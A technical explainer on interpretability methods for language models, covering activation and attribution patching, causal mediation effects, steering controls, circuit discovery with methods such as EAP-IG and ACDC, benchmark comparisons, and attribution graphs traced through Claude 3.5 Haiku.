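loss = (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_swapped) = (4 − 3.2) / 8 = 10%

The same two runs look quite different under other measures. The probability figures assume that the model assigns zero probability to every token except the two colours.

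| Measure | Recovery in the swapped run | Loss in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 62.5% | 10% |
| Probability of "blue" | 74% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The head's clean activation is sufficient to change the answer from "green" to "blue" in the swapped run, but it isn't necessary for the answer "blue" in the clean run, because the colour also reaches the answer by other routes. Copying the head's swapped activation into the clean run causes a loss of 10%, so the rest of the network, which still has clean information, can produce 90% of the gap without the head's clean activation. The head's clean activation recovers 62.5% of the gap when the rest of the network has the wrong information. These shares add up to 152.5%, so the head and the rest of the network partly duplicate each other. Without overlap or interaction, the shares would add up to 100%, and the recovery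 and the loss would be equal.

An operator could therefore try to push the answer towards "blue" at this head, but switching it off would hardly stop the model from naming the right colour. The head may still contribute in normal runs despite the low loss, because backup components may take over when someone disrupts it.

A patch that gave the two colours equal logits would already count as a recovery of 50%, so a recovery of 62.5% is only 12.5 percentage points above that baseline. The operator should also check that the logit of "blue" has risen, because a fall in the logit of "green" alone would also raise the recovery.

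The opposite pattern is also common. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron produces "Prize" only if both words are there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output doesn't recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting the head's output in the clean run stops the neuron from producing "Prize".

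Restoring only the later neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the effects of the earlier components. Components near the output often pass a sufficiency test for this reason, so passing it doesn't show that a component did most of the computation that produced the output.

### Direct and indirect effects

Activation patching in language models goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses a method from causal inference that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, a mediator that also affects the disease. In a network, the treatment is a change to the prompt, and any component can be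 the mediator.

Let y(x, z) be the output on prompt x when the head has activation z, and let z(x) be the head's normal activation on x. In the example above, swapping the colours has the following effects.

- The **total effect** is y(x̃, z(x̃)) − y(x, z(x)) = −4 − 4 = −8.
- The **natural indirect effect** keeps the clean prompt and changes only the head: y(x, z(x̃)) − y(x, z(x)) = 3.2 − 4 = −0.8.
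- The **natural direct effect** changes the prompt and keeps the head's clean activation: y(x̃, z(x)) − y(x, z(x)) = 1 − 4 = −3.

The direct and indirect effects add up to −3.8. The remaining −4.2 appears only when the head and the rest of the network change together. Changing the head has an effect of size 5 in the swapped run but 0.8 in the clean one, and the remainder would be zero if these were equal. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect for the most important attention heads in GPT-2, which surprised them because the model is far from linear.

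One study of gender bias used prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

Measuring effects as relative changes in a ratio can make them look more dependent on one another than they are. If two changes each double a ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3, even if neither influences the other. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects would add up. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, but the choice of measure may explain part of the gap.

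The natural direct effect covers every route that avoids the head, and the indirect effect every route through it. Unlike either effect, path patching shows which later components the head acts on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) traces the method to two papers from 2023. In one simple version, the operator picks a sender and a later receiver and proceeds as follows.

1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
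2. Take the residual stream r that enters the receiver in the clean run, and exchange only the sender's contribution: r′ = r − s(x) + s(x̃), where s is the sender's output.
3. Compute the receiver's output from r′. All the components in between keep their clean outputs.
4. Run the clean prompt again with the receiver's output set to this value, and let the later layers respond.

Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and head B takes A's output as part of its input. A might act only through B, or it might act directly on the model's output while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but path patching from A directly to the model's output can, because it has an effect only in the second case.

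### Activations that the network never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and when this matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even a value taken from a real run may not fit its new context.

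Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. They also found that activations in Llama models altered by mean-difference edits, SAE reconstructions or a version of DAS were farther from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

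Such a divergence does no harm if the later layers ignore it. If they use only the sign of a coordinate, for example, it doesn't matter whether the edit produces an unusually large positive value. But an edit can also activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that takes four numbers and computes three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
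- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
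| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering works in both cases, but in the first case it works only through u₃, which is zero in every natural state. An operator who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced the normal route to "A".

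An edit like this can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which the network gives when a separate context signal exceeds a threshold. In natural states, that threshold is at least 1.25. After the edit to the first B state, it is only 0.75, because u₃ also raises the score for "C". Tests with weak context signals would miss this change. They therefore recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from natural ones and testing the edit in varied contexts.

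Their remedy adds a second term to the loss when training a DAS subspace:

L_total = L_DAS + εL_CL

The new term, L_CL, pulls the activation after a swap towards the average of natural activations with the values the swap should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small ε reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange accuracy. On artificial data, training with a variant of the new term alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the subspaces also worked better on a task they hadn't been trained on.

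Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden routes stay inactive. Another concern, which also applies to mean ablation, is that a network can handle an average of natural activations abnormally. In the small network, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero there, so the network outputs "B".

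### Random directions as a control

A strong push in any direction may disturb the model enough to change its answer. To find out whether the chosen direction matters, researchers add a random vector of the same length and compare the results. If v is the edit and r is a random direction of length 1, the control is

h′ = h + ‖v‖r.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control to test whether one direction determines the language a model writes in. For each of the 24 layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, it chose, from the main directions of variation, the one that best separated English from Chinese sentences. It then added this direction to the residual stream at a strength α, measured in multiples of the average distance between the two languages.

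At layer 18 with α = 5, steering an English prompt towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. For steering from Chinese towards English, the language direction reduced the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random vectors reduced it only to 86.6%. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and not just its length.

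In the late layers of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, random vectors also shifted the language somewhat, so the control was less clear-cut. A successful switch didn't guarantee usable text. Steering at the last layer of either model often led to endless repetition. Srivastav found the best settings for English to Chinese in Qwen at layers 17 to 23.

A random direction is a fairly weak control, because most directions in a 2,048-dimensional space have little effect on the later layers. Pushing the same distance along a direction for another real distinction, such as formal versus informal text, would be a harder test. One random vector isn't enough, because random directions can differ widely in their effects, as Steele and colleagues found. Even with 20 random directions, a chosen direction that is no better than random will beat them all about once in 21 tries.

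Srivastav also projected out the language direction while Qwen was answering Chinese prompts. Doing this in early and middle layers made no difference, but doing it at the last layer reduced the Chinese share of the output from 89.0% to 17.6%, and the model wrote mostly English. He concludes that English is the model's default once the language signal is gone.

But the projection still gives the activation a language value, because it sets the position along the direction to that of the average μ. Here μ is the average over equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so it lies halfway between the two. In the experiment, the model mostly wrote English at this halfway point. If μ had been the average of Chinese sentences alone, the same formula would have set the language value to that of a typical Chinese sentence.

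## Estimating the effects of very many components at once

Patching components one at a time takes one forward pass per component for each pair of prompts. This is practical for the 1,056 components of the hypothetical 32-layer model, but not for much smaller units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in *AtP*. At a hundred runs a second, patching each of them would take about ten months.

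Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. But some of the estimates are badly wrong, and much of the later work is about when that happens and how to correct it with little extra compute.

### One slope for every component

Let L be the output measure, such as the logit difference between "blue" and "green". Let h be a component's activation on the clean prompt and h̃ its activation on the corrupted one. Activation patching measures L(h̃) − L(h) by running the later layers on h̃. Attribution patching replaces L with a straight line through the clean activation, which is a first-order Taylor approximation:

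L(h̃) − L(h) ≈ (h̃ − h) · ∇L(h).

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation h̃.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every activation h.
3. Run one backward pass from L, which gives the slope ∇L(h) for every activation in the network at once.
4. For each component, multiply the difference h̃ − h by the slope.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so estimating the effects of all 1,056 components takes about as long as patching four of them.

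Effects can cancel when averaged over many prompt pairs. If a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, which gives such a head a high score. An operator who wants to push the output in one direction also needs the signed average, which shows that this head is a poor target.

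The same formula works for edges, the connections between components. As in path patching, corrupting the edge from a sender u to a receiver v means adding z̃ᵤ − zᵤ, the change in the sender's output, to the input of v and nowhere else. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect as

(z̃ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where ∇ᵥL is the slope with respect to the receiver's input. They call this edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs no further passes, because the one backward pass already gives the slope at every receiver. By the chain rule, a component's own estimate is the sum of the estimates for its outgoing edges. Exact patching effects don't add up like this in general.

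The saving matters most for edges. An attention head takes separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. It compares the query from the current position with the key from each position it can read, and uses the resulting weights to mix the values from those positions. If researchers count these three inputs separately, the small model GPT-2 has 32,491 edges and the 32-layer model has about 1.6 million. Patching the larger model's edges one by one would take over four hours for each pair of prompts, again at a hundred runs a second.

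### When the slope at one point misleads

Suppose a unit outputs tanh(a), and its input a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output falls from 0.995 to 0, so the true change is −0.995. But tanh is almost flat at 3, where its slope is 0.0099. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in input, −3, and estimates a change of −0.03, about 3% of the true effect. The unit is saturated, meaning that small changes to its input barely affect its output, although a large decrease would.

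Swapping the two prompts makes attribution patching overestimate the effect instead. The slope at a = 0 is 1, so the method estimates that moving a from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3, when the true increase is 1.

We can get a better estimate by averaging the slope at several points along the path from 3 to 0. If we divide the path into five equal parts, their midpoints are 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The slopes there are 0.018, 0.058, 0.181, 0.487 and 0.915, with an average of 0.332. Multiplying by the distance, −3, gives −0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. Integrated gradients, an older method for scoring the importance of a network's inputs, is based on this idea. As we add more points, the average slope times the distance approaches the exact change for a single variable.

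Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the slopes:

(z̃ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x̃ + (k/m)(x − x̃)), for k = 1, …, m.

Here x and x̃ are the token vectors of the two prompts and m is the number of steps. They use m = 5, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

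EAP-IG is less accurate than the midpoint calculation suggests. Its five points include the clean end of the path and leave out the corrupted end. In the tanh example, the points are 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, which gives an estimate of −0.70 rather than −0.995. Blending the prompts also changes every component at once, so the averaged slope for one edge partly reflects everything else being half-corrupted. A variant interpolates between activations one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

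Averaging also solves a problem with using KL divergence as the output measure. Before patching, the divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs is zero, which is its minimum. Its slope there is also zero, so plain attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this by measuring most of its slopes on blended prompts, where the divergence is above its minimum.

On six tasks in GPT-2, the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found with EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Circuits based on exact patching were sometimes better than both.

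### Repairs for attention, cancellation and rescaling

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get low scores from attribution patching. They were less concerned about wrongly high scores, because anyone can patch the highest-scoring components and discard those that have no effect. A component with a wrongly low score never gets that check. They found two common causes of wrongly low scores and corrected for them in a method called AtP*.

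The more common cause was saturated attention. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to a query or key hardly alters the weights. With two positions, the weight is a rescaled tanh, so the error is the same as in the example above. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly after swapping the query or key and uses the slope only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less time than two forward passes.

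The less common cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the straight-line approximation puts the indirect effect at −1.00, an error of 11%, the total estimate is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate for this neuron becomes 1.00. The average over 32 layers is then about 0.03, which is still too low but no longer zero.

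This second correction requires one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Whether it is worth the extra computation depends on the data. On one factual prompt in Pythia 12B, it found the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. But effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another, so the correction helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts.

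They also give a way to bound the effects that the estimates missed. After setting aside the top-scoring components, one patches random sets of the remaining ones and compares, for each component, the average effect of the sets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining component has an effect larger than 0.05". The statement holds only if effects roughly add up, so the method could miss two components that each compensate when the other is patched.

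*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still uses two forward passes and one backward pass but changes what the backward pass computes. Its method, relevance patching, treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constants. For example, the normalisation step in each layer divides the activation by a measure of its size, and relevance patching holds that divisor fixed. For a nonlinear unit, it replaces the slope with the ratio of the unit's output to its input.

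In the tanh example, this ratio is 0.995 / 3, or about 0.332. Multiplying it by −3 gives the exact change, −0.995. The rule is exact here only because the input moves all the way to zero. If the input moves from 3 to 1, the true change is −0.23 but the rule gives −0.66. So relevance patching is also an approximation, with different errors, and only experiments can show which approximation fits real networks better.

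Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts about Mary and John. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Part of the network | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small | MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
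| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | Residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B | MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Relevance patching was better in 23 of 24 comparisons and slightly worse in the other. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. However, it did worst on the largest of the eight models, where no correlation exceeded 0.622. All the prompts also came from one task with three sentence templates. Before relying on the scores, an operator working with a larger model should therefore patch a sample of components and check how well the scores correlate with the measured effects. The rules also depend on the architecture, so someone has to choose them for each new kind of layer.

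### Searching for a circuit

A circuit is a small subgraph that can carry out the behaviour while the rest of the network is corrupted. The simplest way to get one from a list of scores is to keep the edges with the highest scores. This can fail when parts of the network duplicate each other. Suppose heads A and B both bring the colour of Box A to the final position, and either one is enough. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing, so both get a score near zero and drop out of the circuit, which then can't output the colour.

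Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) avoids this by testing edges one at a time while leaving earlier removals in place. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes how ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the network. For each edge, it swaps in the corrupted activation and runs the model. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted. Otherwise, ACDC restores the clean value. In the example, ACDC would remove the edge from A and then keep the edge from B, because removing A's edge makes B's essential.

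The order of the tests determines which of the two heads ends up in the circuit. This hardly matters to someone who wants a working circuit, but it matters for steering. An operator who wanted to stop the model from naming the colour might ablate head B, the only one of the two in the circuit, and find that head A still supplies the answer.

ACDC is slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge. Syed and colleagues compared it with EAP on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known circuits better on two of the tasks. This is surprising because EAP's scores agreed poorly with the exact effects they were meant to approximate (R² = 0.27 on one task in a small model).

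The line of best fit between the two sets of scores had a slope of only 0.531 because the scores are noisy. Syed and colleagues instead conclude from the slope that EAP estimates effects to be about twice as large as they are. But the slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02 and the two sets of scores are almost equally spread out. Syed and colleagues do show that EAP overestimates some of the largest effects, where the output levels off as the edge moves towards its corrupted value.

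The comparison also assumes that the handmade circuits are right, which Syed and colleagues doubt. They recommend using EAP to remove most of the edges and then ACDC to search the rest. In their test, this worked better than EAP alone.

The second kind of search learns which edges to keep. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, called a mask value. The receiver's input becomes a mixture of clean and corrupted contributions,

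Σᵤ [mᵤᵥzᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ)z̃ᵤ],

and gradient descent adjusts the mask values while the network's weights stay fixed. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual objective, which has two terms:

minimise KL(full model, masked model) + λ Σ |mᵤᵥ|.

The first term keeps the output the same, and the second pushes mask values towards zero, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the circuit keeps only the edges whose mask values are above a cut-off.

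Masks take combinations into account because all the edges change together during training. With heads A and B, corrupting both would raise the first term, so at least one of them has to stay. Training takes a lot of compute, since there is one parameter for every edge and each step needs a backward pass, and the search can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. According to Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, the method known as edge pruning has been scaled up to CodeLlama-13B. They add that for SAE features, the number of parameters grows with the square of the dictionary's size. In the 32-layer model, the links between features in adjacent layers alone would need about 130 billion mask values, ten times the number of weights in CodeLlama-13B.

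### How the methods rank

Besides its test of causal variables, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has a track for circuits. The track uses the prompts about Mary and John, two-digit sums, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024 or earlier. Not every model can do every task, so there are eleven combinations of model and task.

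The benchmark measures how faithful a circuit C is with the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every edge corrupted. This is the recovery formula from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. One score, the circuit-model distance, averages the gap between f and 1 over all sizes, so 0 is best. The other, the circuit performance ratio, averages f itself. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may do better than the full model if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

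These are distances for some of the methods.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen | Object colours, Qwen | Hard science questions, Llama | Average over all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
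| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory | – |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts does best on average. Its lead over plain EAP is tiny on the distance but much larger on the performance ratio, where it averages 1.56 and plain EAP averages 0.93. The extra computation is therefore useful mainly for finding the parts that promote a behaviour, which are often the parts an operator wants to steer.

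Exact patching did badly in Qwen, although EAP and EAP-IG are approximations to it. One reason may be that it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. Another may be that testing a circuit means corrupting thousands of edges together, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Better estimates of single effects therefore won't necessarily produce better circuits. However, learned masks are optimized over many edges jointly, and they did not perform best either.

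Both scores also depend little on very small circuits. They average over the share of edges kept, so circuits with more than a tenth of all edges account for 90% of the score. A method that found perfect circuits above that size and useless ones below it would still get a distance of about 0.1. For uses that need a circuit of a few dozen edges, it is better to compare the faithfulness of circuits of that size directly.

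Three teams entered this track in the 2025 shared task. Arad and colleagues report that a method by Nikankin and colleagues achieved the best distances. The method improves how edges are chosen once they have scores. It recalculates EAP-IG scores on many resampled sets of prompts and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. It then fills a fixed part of the circuit with the edges that help most, and the rest with those that have the largest effects, whether positive or negative. Across the nine combinations the team entered, its distance was lower than that of EAP-IG with blended prompts on three, equal on three and higher on three. For object colours in Llama, for example, its distance was 0.45 against 0.14. It had the better performance ratio on seven of the nine.

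Mondorf and colleagues got the best performance ratios by averaging the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. On the prompts about Mary and John in GPT-2, this raised the ratio from 1.85 to 2.43. They entered only three combinations of task and model, none with a model larger than 0.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether averaging also helps in larger models.

EAP-IG was still the standard comparison in 2026. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested eight models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that EAP-IG produced smaller circuits than EAP or a newer variant, EAP-GP, at comparable accuracy. Yin and colleagues fit a regression to recorded activations, which avoids both patching and gradients. Their approach belongs with methods that map links between features.

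### Changing the model so that its circuits are smaller

All these methods take the network as it is, and the circuits they find often have hundreds of edges. Another option is to train the model so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues studied weight-sparse training, in which a new transformer is trained with most of its weights at zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Draye and colleagues instead trained existing models further so that fewer token positions exchange information. According to Senthil Kumar, they reported circuits with up to 97 times fewer edges.

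Senthil Kumar's own method, circuit condensation, also starts from an existing model but targets one behaviour. It repeats the following steps.

1. **Rank.** Score all remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. **Prune.** Corrupt the lowest-scoring 30% of them.
3. **Heal.** Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, until the pruned network matches the original model's output probabilities again.
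4. **Check.** Keep the cut if task accuracy has fallen by at most 0.05 and perplexity on other text has risen by at most 5%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.) Otherwise, undo the cut and try one half as large, down to 5%.

He tested four behaviours in eight models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The full graphs ranged from 2,041 edges in GPT-2 to 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. GPT-2 has fewer edges here than the 32,491 above because he counts all the attention inputs in a layer as one. The condensed circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model, they were smaller than the circuits that EAP-IG found in the unchanged model, on average by a factor of 8.1. When he ran the same loop without training the adapter, the circuits were on average 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so the reduction comes mainly from changing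 the weights.

The benefit depends on the behaviour. Circuits shrank by a factor of about 18 for the prompts about Mary and John and for copying repeated text, by 5.1 for subject-verb agreement, and by 2.7 for completing Python documentation. In one of the two exceptions, agreement in GPT-2, the circuit had 453 edges with condensation and 240 with EAP-IG.

If a circuit is small enough, a program can test every subset of its edges. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar ran this test on 19 circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller subset that still worked. The comparable circuits from the unchanged models had a median of 416 edges, far too many for such a test. He also removed edges in pairs, and every circuit he tested contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects.

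Adaptation makes the model somewhat worse. Perplexity rose by a median of 9% on text that the training loop never used for its checks, more than the 5% that the loop allows on its own test text. The circuit also describes the adapted model, which may not reach its answers in the same way as the original, even though the two models give the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test prompts.

Condensation can miss relevant heads. Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads with known roles in how GPT-2 handles the prompts about Mary and John. EAP-IG on the unchanged model returned 61 heads, including 25 of these, while condensation returned 24, including 17 of these. The nine that condensation missed include three of the eight backup heads, which take over when someone disables the main ones. An operator who planned to disable this behaviour in the original model would need to know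 about those backup heads. This matters less to an operator willing to deploy the adapted model, though the backup heads may still be active there unless the pruned edges stay corrupted.

### Costs and failures

Costs in the table are for one pair of prompts, except for the last two methods, which train on many.

| Method | Cost | What it estimates | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component or edge | The exact effect of each change by itself | Misses parts that back each other up; too slow for edges in large models |
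| Attribution patching, EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The effect if the output were a straight line | Saturated units, cancelling effects, KL divergence as the measure |
| EAP-IG | About five times EAP | The effect from slopes averaged between the two prompts | The other components change as well; few steps leave an error |
| AtP* | As attribution patching, plus less than two forward passes and up to one backward pass per layer | The first-order effect, corrected for attention and cancellation | Other saturated units; no guarantee that nothing is missed |
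| Relevance patching | As attribution patching | The effect with some nonlinear parts held constant | Weaker match in the largest model tested; rules needed for each architecture |
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | Which edges a working circuit needs, given earlier removals | Slow; the result depends on the order of removal |
| Learned masks | A training run with one parameter per edge | A small set of edges that together preserve the output | Memory; may settle on a poor solution |
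| Circuit condensation | Repeated ranking and training | A small circuit in an adapted model | Higher perplexity; may leave out parts of the original mechanism |

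## Mapping how features act on one another and together

Effects on the output show which parts of a network matter, but not what each part acts on. In the box prompt, a feature for "Box A is blue" and a feature that promotes the word "blue" might raise the logit of "blue" by the same amount. The first might work only by activating the second, or each might have its own route to the output. An operator who needs to know which route a feature takes has to measure how features affect one another. The operator also has to know what happens when several features change at once, because the effects of single changes may not add up.

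### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The main obstacle is that MLPs are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that enters the same MLP. The method therefore replaces the MLPs, in six steps.

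1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it uses its features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ, where a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. Training penalises prediction errors and the number and strength of active features.
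2. Run the prompt and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no explanation.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their values for this prompt. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
4. Compute the edges. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the direct paths between the two, including those on which a frozen attention head moves information to another position.
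5. Prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.
6. Change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph.

Suppose a target feature receives edges of 1.0 from one feature, −0.3 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its input is 1.1. If its threshold is 0.8, it is active. Without the first edge, its input would be 0.1 and it would be silent. (These numbers are invented.)

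Pruning uses indirect influence as well as single edges. The program takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales a node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If a feature supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and an earlier feature supplies half of that feature's input, this path gives the earlier feature an influence of 0.3. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

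B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It calculates influence using absolute values, so two paths that cancel each other both count as influential. A completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input, weighted by their influence, comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, and a stricter cut to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70.

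### An addition traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues' clearest example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph contains parallel paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit. On the size paths, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate features for a sum of roughly 92. On the last-digit paths, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for this combination of digits, which supports sums ending in 5. Late features combine the size and the last digit into 95.

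To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of one whole group of features at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. If reversing the "ends in 9" features had likewise made the model add 6 to itself, it would have answered 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path would fail, but it didn't reliably predict the new answer.

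These tests are fairly lenient. The researchers grouped the features by hand, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions. In a deployed model, changing the same features can also change the attention weights and so alter the effect, so an operator has to repeat the test without fixing them.

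In a broader check, the researchers compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second's activation, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small changes to activations in the frozen replacement and in the original model. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better for suggesting which features to test than for predicting the size of effects many layers later.

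### What attribution graphs leave out

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head took it from that position. For the box prompt, a graph would probably show an edge from the word "blue" to a feature that promotes "blue". It wouldn't show why the model read the colour of Box A rather than Box B, which is what needs explaining in this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They report many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

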